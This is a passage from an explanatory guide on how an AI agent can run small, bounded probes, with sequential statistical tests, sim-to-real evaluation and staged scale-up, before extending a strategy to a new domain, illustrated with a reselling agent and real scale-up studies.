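| Weight of a textbook result | Estimated success rate for phones |
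|---|---|
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 0.02 | 59% |
| 0 | 41% |

At a weight of 0.5, the estimate is still above the 70% the agent needs, even though 12 of its 20 phones lost money. The better the agent's original record and the more familiar the new domain looks, the longer the old results will outweigh the new ones. At a weight of zero, the estimate depends only on the phone results, but before the first purchase it would be 50%, which only reflects a lack of data.

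These methods can all be wrong about phones for the same reason, because each extends past experience to similar cases. The agent's own confidence may have the same weakness. If all four give a positive result for phones, that is much weaker evidence than four independent positive results. Kaddour and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared their three models' estimates from before attempting the tasks. The models agreed on whether a task would succeed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

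## How to design a small probe

A probe is a small trial that tests whether a strategy transfers. It has a stated question, a limit on losses, and a possible result that would lead the agent not to extend the strategy. For example, an agent considering whether to extend its strategy to phones can get more direct evidence by buying a few.

The textbook agent could test whether its rule makes a profit on at least 70% of phones, the rate it needs to break even. It buys ten phones, chosen at random from the listings its rule would accept, each from a different seller. If fewer than seven make a profit, it does not scale up. The company sets aside $2,300, enough for ten phones at $200 each plus $30 each in costs, and the agent can't draw on the textbook money. This budget may not limit every loss, though. If a stolen phone got the company's marketplace account suspended, the textbook business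 would stop too, so the probe should use a separate account if the site allows one.

### Trials that nobody intends to stop

Many small trials look like probes but have no result that would end the project. One is the demonstration, in which the organiser already believes that something works and wants to show others how, as when an agent buys three beautifully described phones to impress the company. Another is the slow start, in which the agent buys five phones in the first week and ten in the next, and plans to keep growing whatever happens.

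*The multiple purposes of policy piloting and their consequences* (Ettelt, Mays and Allen, 2015) examines three pilot programmes in English health and social care. One, run in thirteen local authorities, gave people who needed care a budget to buy their own services. Evaluators compared them with a randomly chosen group who received the usual services. Less than a year after the pilot began, a new minister announced that the budgets would become national policy. Local staff had to prepare for this while explaining to people in the comparison group why they couldn't have a budget yet. Another programme ran a randomised trial of technology for monitoring people at home, with over 6,000 participants, while the government paid for a network that encouraged health services to invest in the technology.

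Ettelt and colleagues conclude that officials used the pilots mainly to promote government policy and persuade sceptics. Three cases are too few to show how common this is, but these three had unusually thorough independent evaluations. A trial isn't a probe if nobody will act on a bad result, however rigorous its method. It can still teach people how to carry out a decision they have already made.

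Before it buys the first phone, the agent should therefore write down what would make it stop. Medical researchers do something similar in pilot trials, which test whether a larger trial is practical and let them abandon it, as *Inclusion of progression criteria in external randomised pilot trials* notes. *Recommendations for progression criteria during external randomised pilot trial design* (Mellor, Albury and colleagues, 2023) advises researchers to set the criteria for proceeding in advance, because they may be too optimistic once they know the results. Many teams use a traffic-light system in which green means go, amber means make changes and red means stop.

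Mellor and colleagues treat these thresholds as guidelines, partly because a small trial can miss one by chance. That suits a research team looking for ways to repair a trial. It is riskier when the agent that runs the probe also interprets the result and gets to expand if the probe passes, because it can find an excuse for almost any unprofitable phone. If five or six of the ten phones make a profit, the agent could change its rule and run a new probe, but it shouldn't reinterpret the old result as a pass.

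### What a probe is worth

Suppose that scale-up would gain 100 if the strategy transfers and lose 150 if it doesn't, in hundreds of dollars. The agent gives transfer a 40% chance, and staying out of phones costs nothing. Going straight in is worth an average of

$$0.4 \times 100 - 0.6 \times 150 = -50,$$

so without a probe the agent should stay out.

A perfect probe would always give the right answer, so the agent would scale up only if the strategy transfers. This has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40. If running the probe reduces that by 10, the plan's expected value is 30.

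Now suppose the probe is right 80% of the time, whether or not the strategy transfers. There is a 32% chance that the strategy transfers and the agent scales up, and a 12% chance that the agent scales up by mistake. The plan is worth

$$0.32 \times 100 - 0.12 \times 150 - 10 = +4.$$

| | 40% chance of transfer | 70% chance of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight in | −50 | +25 |
| Perfect probe, then decide | +30 | +60 |
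| Probe that is right 80% of the time, then decide | +4 | +37 |

At 70%, going straight in already looks profitable, but the imperfect probe adds another 12 because it often prevents the loss of 150.

Decision theorists call the expected benefit of collecting a particular set of data the expected value of sample information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes this from the expected value of perfect information, which is the expected benefit of removing all uncertainty. Even before its cost is subtracted, a probe can't be worth more than this second value. In the example, that limit is 40 at a 40% chance of transfer and 45 at a 70% chance (70 with perfect information, minus the 25 expected from using the strategy without a probe).

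A probe is worth nothing if no result would change the agent's decision. At a 40% chance of transfer, a probe that is right less than 69% of the time is useless even if it is free, because the agent should stay out whatever the result. The probe that is right 80% of the time and costs 10 is worth running if the chance of transfer is between about 36% and 79%. The agent should stay out below that range and go straight in above it. To decide whether to probe, the agent therefore needs a precise estimate of its chances only if they are near one end of the range.

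Adopting a strategy that doesn't transfer and rejecting one that does are not equally harmful. Suppose the agent makes its test stricter, so that the test is right 90% of the time when the strategy doesn't transfer but only 70% of the time when it does. At a 40% chance of transfer, this raises the plan's value from +4 to +9. At a 70% chance, it lowers the value from +37 to +34.5, because the agent now rejects a working strategy more often.

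These calculations assume that a failed scale-up loses the full 150. If the company would notice the failure and stop after losing 30, scaling up immediately with a 40% chance of success would be worth +22, while the imperfect probe would be worth about +18. A separate probe is most useful when scale-up is hard to reverse or its losses take a long time to appear.

### How many phones to buy

Suppose the agent's rule makes a profit on 80% of phones if it transfers and 50% if it doesn't. If the agent tests the rule on 10 phones and requires a profit on at least 7, it will reach the right conclusion 88% of the time when the rule transfers and 83% of the time when it doesn't. Testing 20 phones and requiring a profit on at least 14 raises those figures to 91% and 94%.

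Small differences take far more trials to detect. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics research, success rates of 60% and 70% over 20 trials may differ only by chance. To distinguish two robot policies with those true rates, researchers need about 356 trials of each, and they would still miss the difference one time in five.

When nothing has gone wrong yet, a simple formula gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible. If each trial fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives approximately

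$$p = \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be about 10% after 30 trials without a failure. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations.

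The formula is an approximation that applies to more than about 30 trials. For a robot that succeeds 20 times out of 20, *Physical AI* gives a lower limit of 83.2% on the true success rate, using a slightly stricter standard. A single failure in 30 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 10% to 15%.

How much the agent needs to rule out depends on the decision. It can tolerate ordinary faults in up to 30% of phones, and nine good phones in a row would be enough to make a higher rate unlikely, because 0.7⁹ is about 4%. A rare but ruinous problem is different. (The next section covers losses too rare for a probe of this size to reveal.)

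The trials also have to be independent. Ten phones from one seller may all come from the same damaged batch, so testing all ten may reveal little more than testing one. Robot trials can have the same problem if they share an operator or a set-up. The tester also has to be able to notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly and for how long researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a report that they found none. The textbook agent should therefore count a sale as a success only after the return period has ended.

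### When to stop early

An agent can save money by stopping a probe early, but only under the right rule. The simplest rule is to stop once the result can no longer change. With ten phones and a pass mark of seven, the probe has failed as soon as four phones lose money. If only half of phones make a profit, the agent will buy about 7.4 on average instead of ten, with the same chance of a wrong answer.

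Stopping a probe as soon as the results look good is a serious error. Suppose the agent checks after every phone from the third onwards and declares success once at least 70% have made a profit. If the true rate is 50%, the agent will wrongly declare success by the tenth phone 38% of the time, compared with 17% if it waits for all ten, because it has eight chances to catch a lucky streak instead of one. If the strategy has a 40% chance of transferring, the ten-phone probe is worth about 20 before costs if the agent waits, but only about 3 if it stops early on good results.

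Companies make the same mistake in A/B tests, which show different versions of a web page to different users. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) warns that the usual statistics are unreliable if someone watches the results continuously and uses them to decide when to stop. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and tested the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The false-positive rate rose far above the intended 5% with a conventional test but stayed below 5% with a test designed for repeated checking.

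This second kind of test is called a sequential test, and an agent can build one from a series of imaginary bets. The agent starts with $1. Each profitable phone multiplies its money by 1.3, and each unprofitable one multiplies it by 0.3. If exactly 70% of phones make a profit, the bets are fair, because 0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1. If fewer do, the agent loses money on average. In either case, its chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however often it checks. So if it reaches $20, it can stop and conclude that more than 70% of phones make a profit. With these stakes, that takes 12 profitable phones in a row, compared with nine in a test of fixed length. The sequential test needs more phones because it lets the agent stop or continue at any time.

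Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, reduce the number of trials needed by setting a maximum in advance. Their method, STEP, spreads the permitted risk of a false result over the planned trials, then calculates whether the tester should stop or continue at each possible tally of successes. In one simulated comparison between policies that succeeded 40% and 56% of the time, STEP needed 131 trials of each, while a test with no maximum needed 192.

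Two of their experiments measured how well a robot's policy worked under changed conditions. In the first, a robot that cleaned up spills succeeded in 80% of trials with a towel and mug like those in its training, but in only 28% with a different towel and a taller mug. The researchers ran 50 trials in each condition, but the sequential tests they compared would have detected the drop within 7 to 14. In the second, a robot put a carrot on a plate, and the researchers varied how often other objects were lying around. It succeeded in 68% of trials in one condition and 59% in the other, with 100 trials each, and none of the tests could establish whether the difference was real. The researchers estimate that a reliable answer would require a limit of about 500 trials per condition. An inconclusive probe is therefore not evidence that a strategy has transferred.

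Recording more than success or failure can also shorten a test. A robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves both score zero if only complete success counts. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela et al., 2026) uses a betting test that allows for partial credit. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of fixed length, and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests that recorded only success or failure. The textbook agent could record its profit on each phone, to distinguish a phone that lost $5 because prices fell from one that lost $140 because it was faulty.

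### Which cases to test

A probe of the easiest cases is almost worthless. Suppose the agent buys ten phones sealed in their boxes, and 90% of such phones make a profit. The probe will pass about 99% of the time, whether or not the rule works on the four-fifths of phones that aren't sealed. If the agent then starts buying all kinds of phones, it has paid for the probe and still takes nearly the same risk as if it had skipped it.

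The agent should use its purchases to test the cause it is most unsure about. For phones, that is whether low prices signal hidden faults, so it should buy used phones and inspect them. Similarly, *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) lets a coding agent run a small test that reveals one unknown, such as which character separates the columns in a file, before it commits to an answer. The textbook agent should also record why each phone lost money. Four failures in ten are enough reason to stop, but knowing that all four phones had worn batteries suggests a rule it could try next.

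Most of the cases should be typical, and the agent should choose them at random so that it doesn't favour listings it already likes. It should add some hard cases, such as older phones with vague descriptions, because random selection may produce too few of them. But it has to keep the two groups separate when calculating the success rate. Suppose 80% of listings are typical and 20% are hard, and the agent buys ten of each. Eight typical phones and three hard ones make a profit. The simple average is 55%, which looks like a clear failure because the agent needs 70% to break even. Weighted by each group's share of the market, the success rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70%, so the agent would break even. It might do better by buying only typical phones, a narrower extension than the one it first considered.

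An agent can also use its results so far to choose the next case. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) build a model of how well several robot policies perform on many tasks, and update it after each trial. The model uses written task descriptions to estimate which tasks are related, so a result on one task also changes the estimates for similar ones. They then choose the trials they expect to learn most from. This reduced the effort of testing, but an agent that relies on descriptions could repeat the original mistake of treating phones and textbooks as alike.

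### A few real trials and many simulated ones

Robot trials are slow because someone has to put the objects back each time. Simulated trials are faster, but a simulator may not match the real world. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) describes SureSim, a method that combines the two by using a small number of real trials to measure and correct the simulator's error.

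The researchers run many trials in simulation and repeat a randomly chosen few of them with a real robot. In its simplest form, the estimate of real performance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(Y_j - f_j).$$

The first term is the average score $f_i$ in $N$ simulated trials. The second is the average difference between the real score $Y_j$ and the simulated score $f_j$ in $n$ matched pairs. Suppose a robot scores 70% in 700 simulated trials. In 60 matched pairs, it scores 72% in simulation and 60% in reality. The simulator overestimates the score by 12 points, so the estimate of real performance is 70% minus 12 points, or 58%.

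In one experiment, Badithela and colleagues trained a policy to put a tomato on a plate and tested whether it could handle other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They used 60 real objects with matching simulations and up to 700 more simulated objects. Simulated and real scores correlated at 0.72, and the method cut the number of real trials needed for an equally precise estimate by over 25%. For a version of π0, the correlation was 0.59 and the reduction was over 20%.

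The saving disappeared when the researchers left out one difficult starting position, because the correlation between simulated and real scores fell to about −0.05. Simulated trials help only if the difference between real and simulated scores varies less than the real scores do. The tester can't know this without some matched pairs of real and simulated trials, so it makes sense to run a few before building a large simulation.

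Researchers have since extended the approach. *X4Val* (2026) trains a neural network to predict real results from simulated ones without matched pairs, which is useful when the real data come from an older version of the policy. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine simulators with a betting test, which also lets the tester stop early.

The textbook agent would gain less from this approach. It could use later sale prices to predict the profit on 1,000 old phone listings, then buy 20 phones to measure how much it overestimated profit on average. But the listings don't show which phones were faulty, so the agent would still need to buy almost as many phones as it would without them.

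## What a small success cannot show

Suppose the textbook agent buys ten phones and eight make a profit. At that rate, the agent will average 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 140 = $20 a phone. The company now wants it to buy a thousand, but the larger business could still lose money. Ten phones may be too few to include a rare disaster, or they may have come from an unusually good place to buy. Buying a thousand may change the market or the way the agent works. Some phones may also fail months after the agent has counted them as successes.

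### Failures too rare to appear

Suppose one phone in 200 is stolen, and selling a stolen phone gets the company's marketplace account suspended at a cost of $10,000. A ten-phone probe has a 95% chance (0.995¹⁰) of including no stolen phones, but the agent should expect five among a thousand. Those five suspensions would cost $50,000, or $50 per phone, which turns a profit of $20 per phone into a loss of $30. By the rule of three, the agent would need about 600 purchases without a stolen phone to rule out a risk of this size with 95% confidence.

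### Places chosen because they were favourable

Now suppose the agent runs its probe in a university town, because it already buys textbooks there. Students who upgrade tend to sell phones in good condition, and 80% of purchases there make a profit, compared with 60% elsewhere. If a tenth of all listings come from such towns, the overall rate is 62%, and an agent buying across all listings loses an average of $16 a phone. Choosing the ten phones at random from the town's listings doesn't help, because those listings don't represent the whole market.

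*Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (Allcott, 2015) measured this effect across 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million US households. The company Opower worked with electricity suppliers to send customers letters comparing their energy use with their neighbours' and suggesting ways to save. The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites and by an average of 1.26% at the next 101.

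Ten successful trials around the country did not let Allcott predict savings accurately for later households, even with detailed data on the 508,000 households in the trials. Allcott used two methods to adjust for differences between the early and later households, much as the transport formula does, but the predictions were still 0.41 and 0.66 percentage points too high. Adjusting with one method raised the forecast, because more of the later homes had electric heating, which went with larger savings. For a national programme, errors of this size would overstate the first year's savings by $560 million to $920 million.

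Part of the explanation is that suppliers in richer, more environmentalist areas adopted the programme sooner, and their customers responded more. Many suppliers also began with their heaviest users, who had the most to cut, and sent the letters to other customers later. Allcott points out that this was sensible, since a company with limited capacity should start where it will save the most. But it is a mistake to treat the early results as typical. The later sites still saved energy, so a smaller effect doesn't always make a scale-up a failure. An agent that needs 70% of its phones to make a profit can tolerate less of a drop.

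In the 1990s, two large trials tested an operation to clear the carotid artery in the neck, and admitted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. The results were good, and use of the operation nearly doubled. Allcott describes a later study by Wennberg and others, which found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been the better choice for some patients at those hospitals.

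### What growth changes

A thousand purchases can push up the price of bargains and attract imitators, as Long-Term Capital Management's trades did. People can also react to a project's size for political reasons.

In 2009, Kenya's government announced it would fund extra teachers on fixed-term contracts. Contract teachers cost much less than permanent ones, and in theory they keep their jobs only if they teach well. An earlier charity-run trial in western Kenya had raised test scores. In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (2018), Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three groups of 64. The first group got no extra teacher, the second could hire a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, and the third could hire one through the government on the same terms.

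Test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. In the government's schools they rose by 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. These figures are adjusted for the schools' earlier scores, which happened to be higher in the government group. Without the adjustment, the gains are 0.15 and 0.12, and the gap almost disappears. Bold and colleagues give good reasons for adjusting, but the contrast is less certain than it would appear from a summary of the study.

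The trial began in June 2010. In October, before it had produced results, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country, and the national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs and union wages for them. Bold and colleagues suggest that teachers on government contracts stopped believing that their jobs depended on their work, and they found signs of this only in the government's schools. Those teachers also waited longer for their pay, and longer delays were associated with smaller gains. The researchers regard these explanations as more tentative than the test score results. If these explanations are right, a trial of 64 schools without the national hiring would have missed the problem, because 64 teachers are too few to prompt a national protest.

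### A loan programme in Bangladesh

Growth can also change the organisation that runs a project. In northern Bangladesh, farm work and money run short before the main harvest. In a trial with 1,900 households, researchers offered some of them a loan or grant of about $9 if someone left to find work. The money was enough for a return bus ticket and a few days' food. According to VoxDev's *The path to scale* (2017), the share of households that sent someone rose from 36% to 58%, and people in the households offered money ate 550 to 700 more calories a day. A second trial in 2014 was also positive. Evidence Action's *Exited Programs* reports that the charity then built a programme called No Lean Season, which made over 40,000 loans in 2017.

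That year's results were very different. *No Lean Season 2017 summary of results* (Bryan, Mobarak and colleagues, 2018) compared villages where the programme offered loans with villages in areas it had not entered. The loans raised migration by about 1 percentage point (95% interval roughly −6 to +8) and had no detectable effect on income, food spending or calories.

One obvious possible cause was crowding, in which so many people leave for work at once that jobs run out or wages fall. The first trial was unlikely to reveal this because it involved only about 14% of the households in each village, according to GiveWell's *Conditional Subsidies for Seasonal Labor Migration in Northern Bangladesh*. In *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale*, Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues (2023) looked for crowding in villages that got no loans but were surrounded by villages that did. If anything,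 slightly more people left the villages without loans, though the 2017 data had hinted at the opposite.

Mitchell and colleagues blame the way the lender managed its staff. It judged loan officers by how many loans they made, and the easiest people to lend to are those who already plan to travel, who gain little from a loan. In 2018, just over half of the households that should have received an offer remembered one, and those most likely to travel anyway were more likely to remember. This evidence is indirect, because people who had no use for a loan may have forgotten the offer. The loans raised migration by 12 percentage points that year in the original districts, but not at all in neighbouring districts where households had similar incomes, education and histories of migration.

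A company could make the same mistake with phones. If it runs twenty copies of the agent and judges each by the number of phones it buys, the copies will favour phones that are easy to get, including ones other dealers have turned down.

### Harms that arrive late

The agent counts a phone sale as a success once the return period ends, perhaps after 30 days. Suppose the company also offers a one-year guarantee, and one phone in five needs a $200 refund nine months after the sale because its battery has died. The refunds would cost an average of $40 per phone sold, twice the expected profit, but the probe's results would be the same as if every battery were sound.

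Benefits can also change with time. When the researchers in Bangladesh returned one and three years after the original offer, the households were still more likely to send someone away, but by 8 to 10 percentage points instead of 22. This was encouraging, since nobody had paid them again, but a forecast that assumed the first year's effect would last would have been more than twice too high.

### List's account of why effects shrink

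The economist John List calls the loss of benefit at larger scale a "voltage drop". Between 50% and 90% of programmes suffer one, according to ANU's *Making evidence scalable from the start can prevent policy 'voltage drops'*. In VoxDev's *Scaling policy ideas in developing countries* (2025), List gives five causes:

- The original result was a false positive, so there was no real benefit to lose.
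- The people in the trial were unlike those the full programme serves.
- The programme has side effects on others that grow with its size.
- It becomes more expensive to run as it expands.
- The circumstances of the trial, such as the quality of the staff, don't hold elsewhere.

Luck can make results shrink even when the strategy works. Suppose exactly 70% of phones make a profit, and the agent scales up only if at least seven of the ten phones in a probe do. The probes that pass will show an average success rate of 79%, because that average leaves out the unlucky ones. The rate will then fall to 70% at full scale, although nothing about phones has changed.

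List advises imagining the full programme first, asking what would be hardest to maintain, and building that into the original trial. An ordinary trial compares the best version of an idea with nothing. List would add a third group, "Option C", which gets the version that people could deliver at scale. If a programme will need thousands of home visitors, its trial should therefore include visitors of ordinary ability as well as excellent ones. Issues in Science and Technology's *Will It Scale?* describes a smart thermostat that failed to deliver its promised savings because most customers undid its energy-saving settings. The thermostat's engineers could have found this out by testing the settings that customers chose.

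For phones, the agent should inspect some of its purchases only as thoroughly as it could inspect a thousand. If it spends two hours examining each of the ten, it will learn only how a business that can spend two hours on every phone would do. Examining some phones thoroughly is still useful, because if only the quickly inspected ones do badly, the agent knows that the inspection is at fault and not the whole idea. But even with realistic inspections, a trial of ten purchases is too small to show how buying a thousand would affect the market.

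### Growth in stages

A small probe is still worth running, even though a success leaves so much open. Most of these gaps make results look better in a probe than they would at full scale, so a failure is informative. An agent that loses money on phones in a friendly university town has little reason to try anywhere else. A success justifies a somewhat larger trial, and the company can grow in stages, checking the results of each one and keeping the ability to reverse it.

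Suppose that after the probe, the company thinks there is a 60% chance that phones will earn $20 each at full scale and a 40% chance they will lose $50 each. Buying a thousand at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 20,000 − 0.4 × 50,000 = −$8,000. If the company instead checks its results after 50 phones and again after 250, the expected value depends on when it notices a failure.

| When the company notices and stops | Loss if the strategy fails | Average value of the plan |
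|---|---|---|
| After 50 phones | $2,500 | +$11,000 |
| After 250 phones | $12,500 | +$7,000 |
| After all 1,000 | $50,000 | −$8,000 |

The plan is worth starting as long as the company would notice a failure before the 600th phone.

No Lean Season grew roughly like this, and its checks worked because each large trial had a comparison group. In the villages without loans, between a quarter and a third of households sent someone away for work anyway. The lender's records alone would have shown thousands of borrowers leaving for work and made the programme look like a success. Evidence Action's *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* explains that the charity stopped raising money for the programme in November 2018 and planned to decide its future after another trial. The charity closed the programme in 2019, before those results were in, because it had also broken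 with its local partner over bribery allegations, which an investigation could not confirm. It did not conclude that paying people to migrate never works.

The 2017 expansion also changed too much at once. The programme grew, set loan targets and relaxed its rules on who could borrow, all in a year of severe floods. Bryan and colleagues could rule out the new borrowers as the sole cause, but other possible causes remained. A company that doubles its phone purchases should therefore avoid entering new cities in the same month.

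### Losses that nobody can reverse

Expanding in stages limits a loss that builds up gradually, but stopping can't undo a sudden one. In January 2019, a truck fell onto a shelter at a Bangladeshi brick kiln and killed 13 migrant workers. Five came from households in No Lean Season, and four of those were boys aged 15 to 17. The programme barred migrants under 18, but an adult could still pass the money to a teenager. Evidence Action found no evidence that the programme had increased underage migration, and says the accident did not cause the closure. A harm that strikes one household in 20,000 has a 91% chance of not appearing in a trial of 1,900 households, but should strike about twice among 40,000.

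In the stolen-phone example, the agent is 99% likely to meet at least one stolen phone by the thousandth purchase, whether it buys them in one batch or in five. Buying in stages helps only if the company can survive the first loss and learn from it. The company therefore has to take precautions before it starts buying, such as refusing any phone whose serial number the agent can't check against a register of stolen phones. If no precaution makes the worst loss bearable, the company should stay out, even if the probe went perfectly.

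A project can also become hard to reverse while it is still growing. Kenya's ministry hired its 18,000 teachers on non-renewable two-year contracts. Eleven months later they became "permanent and pensionable", a month before researchers gave the trial's final tests. By then, those who had gained from the expansion had a strong reason to resist reversing it. A phone business makes similar but smaller commitments when it leases a warehouse or sells guarantees.

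### Harms slower than the stages

A check after 250 phones won't catch a battery problem if the company sells all 250 before the first battery dies. Suppose it sells 100 phones in the first month and refund claims start nine months later. If it keeps selling at the same rate, it will sell another 800 before the first claim. Those 800 phones will earn $16,000 if the batteries are sound, but lose $16,000 after refunds if one in five fails. Stopping after the first 100 to wait for claims makes sense only if the company thinks a battery problem is at least as likely as not.

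It also has options between waiting and carrying on. It could sell 20 phones a month until the first claims are due, which would cut the possible gain and loss by four-fifths. It could shorten the guarantee, although that would pass the cost of battery failures to customers without preventing any. Or it could look for an earlier sign of the same fault, such as a battery's remaining capacity on the day of sale. The agent's records can't yet show whether low capacity predicts failure nine months later, so it would need data from a repair shop or an established dealer.

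## Training and testing agents to probe before they commit

The benefit of a probe can far outweigh the effort it takes, but an agent will run one only if its training or instructions lead it to. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many practice tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned the most reward. The reward usually comes from finished work, such as code that passes its tests. Designers also tend to pick tasks they know can be solved, because an automatic grader needs a right answer for comparison. An agent that investigates a task, finds that it can't be done and stops will score zero, the same as an agent that fails.

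Suppose an agent practises extending its strategy to new markets, and the strategy transfers to 40% of them. A successful extension scores 1, staying out scores 0, and a probe that always shows correctly whether the strategy transfers subtracts 0.05 from the score.

| | A failed extension scores 0 | A failed extension scores −1.5 | A failed extension scores −1.5, but the strategy transfers everywhere |
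|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight in | +0.40 | −0.50 | +1.00 |
| Probe, then decide | +0.35 | +0.35 | +0.95 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training with the usual scoring (first column) would discourage the agent from probing. Penalizing failure fixes this, but only if the strategy fails in some of the practice markets.

The argument applies to probes that are useful because they let the agent withdraw. Ordinary training can reward a probe that helps the agent finish, such as when a coding assistant reads a file before editing it. Rewarding withdrawal alone is not enough, because it led Chen and colleagues' agent to complete fewer of the tasks that were possible.

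### Calibrate-Then-Act

An agent that has learned to probe may do so out of habit, regardless of the cost. To prevent this, Ding and colleagues designed Calibrate-Then-Act, in which a separate step first estimates the probabilities of the things the agent doesn't know. The agent is then given those estimates and the costs, and reasons about whether to investigate further or commit.

Their simplest task is a game with three boxes, one of which holds a prize. The agent can commit to a box or check one first, but each check shrinks the prize. The best policy is to commit to the most likely box if its probability of holding the prize is higher than the fraction of the prize that would remain after another check, and to check that box otherwise.

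Suppose the probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%. Committing immediately wins 0.60 of the prize on average. If each check leaves 90% of the prize, checking the likeliest box and playing optimally from there wins 0.86. If each check leaves only half, checking first wins 0.45, so the agent should commit immediately.

Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, followed the best policy in 94 of 100 games when it received the probabilities, and in 23 when it didn't. The second result is little evidence of how well it reasons, since nobody can reliably follow the policy without knowing the probabilities. But when the model had the probabilities and couldn't reason before acting, it followed the policy in only 20 games.

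In the second task, the model answered 1,000 questions about obscure facts, either from memory or after a search that cut its reward to between 10% and 65% of the full amount. Suppose the model would be right 58% of the time after searching, and a search halves the reward. Its expected reward from searching is then 0.29, so it should search only if its chance of answering correctly from memory is below 29%. The model's confidence was far too high to use in this calculation, but rescaling it to fit past results cut its calibration error from 0.62 to 0.03. With the rescaled estimates, the average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293, compared with 0.213 for always searching and 0.226 for never searching.

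In the third task, the agent had to load the data file mentioned earlier without knowing which character separated the columns, which quotation mark the file used or whether to skip a header row. It could test one of these or run its code and see what happened. A small separate model guessed the format from the file's name and was right 67% of the time, about as often as the data allowed.

After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, even when a test reduced its reward more than an attempt did. An agent trained with the estimates adapted to the size of these reductions. It gave slightly fewer right answers than the first agent (99.1% against 99.7%) but had a higher average reward (0.268 against 0.259) because it lost less reward to testing.

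These gains are small, and the tasks leave out much of the textbook agent's problem. Every question has an answer, the worst score is zero, and the agent is never better off quitting. The format guesser had also learned from 1,400 files of the same kind. An agent considering phones doesn't have that many past phone purchases to learn from, so its estimates would be worse. Ding and colleagues found that the benefit declined gradually as the guesser became less accurate, which suggests that rough estimates can still help.

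### Repeating a test or trying something new

An agent with a budget for a probe has to decide how to spend it. The textbook agent could buy ten phones of one model and learn a lot about that model, or it could buy ten different models. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested how five language models make this choice by allowing each one 60 measurements in a simulated laboratory.

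The laboratory has 160,000 candidates, each named by four letters. Only 7% of them work, and the model isn't told which. Each measurement returns a candidate's true value plus an error of about 7%. For a candidate worth 7.7, a single reading is typically off by about 0.56, and the average of four readings by about 0.28. After 15 rounds of four measurements, the model names one candidate and receives its true value as a score.

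The researchers used one set of values generated by a formula and two from real protein experiments, with the letters scrambled so that no model could rely on memorized answers. The table gives results for the generated set and for one protein, GB1. The best possible score is 8.76 for both.

| | Repeat measurements, generated set | Score | Repeat measurements, GB1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
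| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The scripted rule re-tests its best candidate a fixed number of times each round and otherwise changes one letter of it at random. This simple rule beat every model on the generated set, though it had an advantage because the researchers chose the number of repeats after seeing which worked best. GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than the rule on GB1, but that lead is uncertain.

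Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 measured the same candidates again far too often. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash tried an average of 3.9 different candidates with its 60 measurements, and DeepSeek tried 2.4. On the generated set, all three chose almost perfectly among the candidates they had measured, but they had never measured the good ones.

Karim and Keon gave these three models different kinds of help to find out why they repeated measurements. Neither a running summary of their readings nor a note on how the values were built changed the share of repeats by more than five percentage points. A list of untried candidates reduced repeats in all three models. On GB1, it also raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek most of the way to the scripted rule's score. The models seem to have repeated measurements because they had run short of new things to try, not because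 they had lost track of their results.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake on the generated set, often choosing a candidate it had measured only once. The researchers replayed its campaigns and used the last round to re-test its leading candidates, but this recovered only about a quarter of what it had lost by choosing badly. By then it may have been too late to tell which candidates were good and which had scored well by chance.

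The models had no tools and no memory beyond the record of their measurements, so an agent with better software might outperform them. The right share of repeats varied greatly, from about a quarter on the generated set to almost none on GB1, so a fixed instruction to "test everything twice" would work poorly. A list takes little effort to provide, though. The textbook agent's owner could list the kinds of phone it hasn't tried, such as older models or phones from sellers with no history, and let the agent choose from them.

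### Exploration that carries over to new tasks

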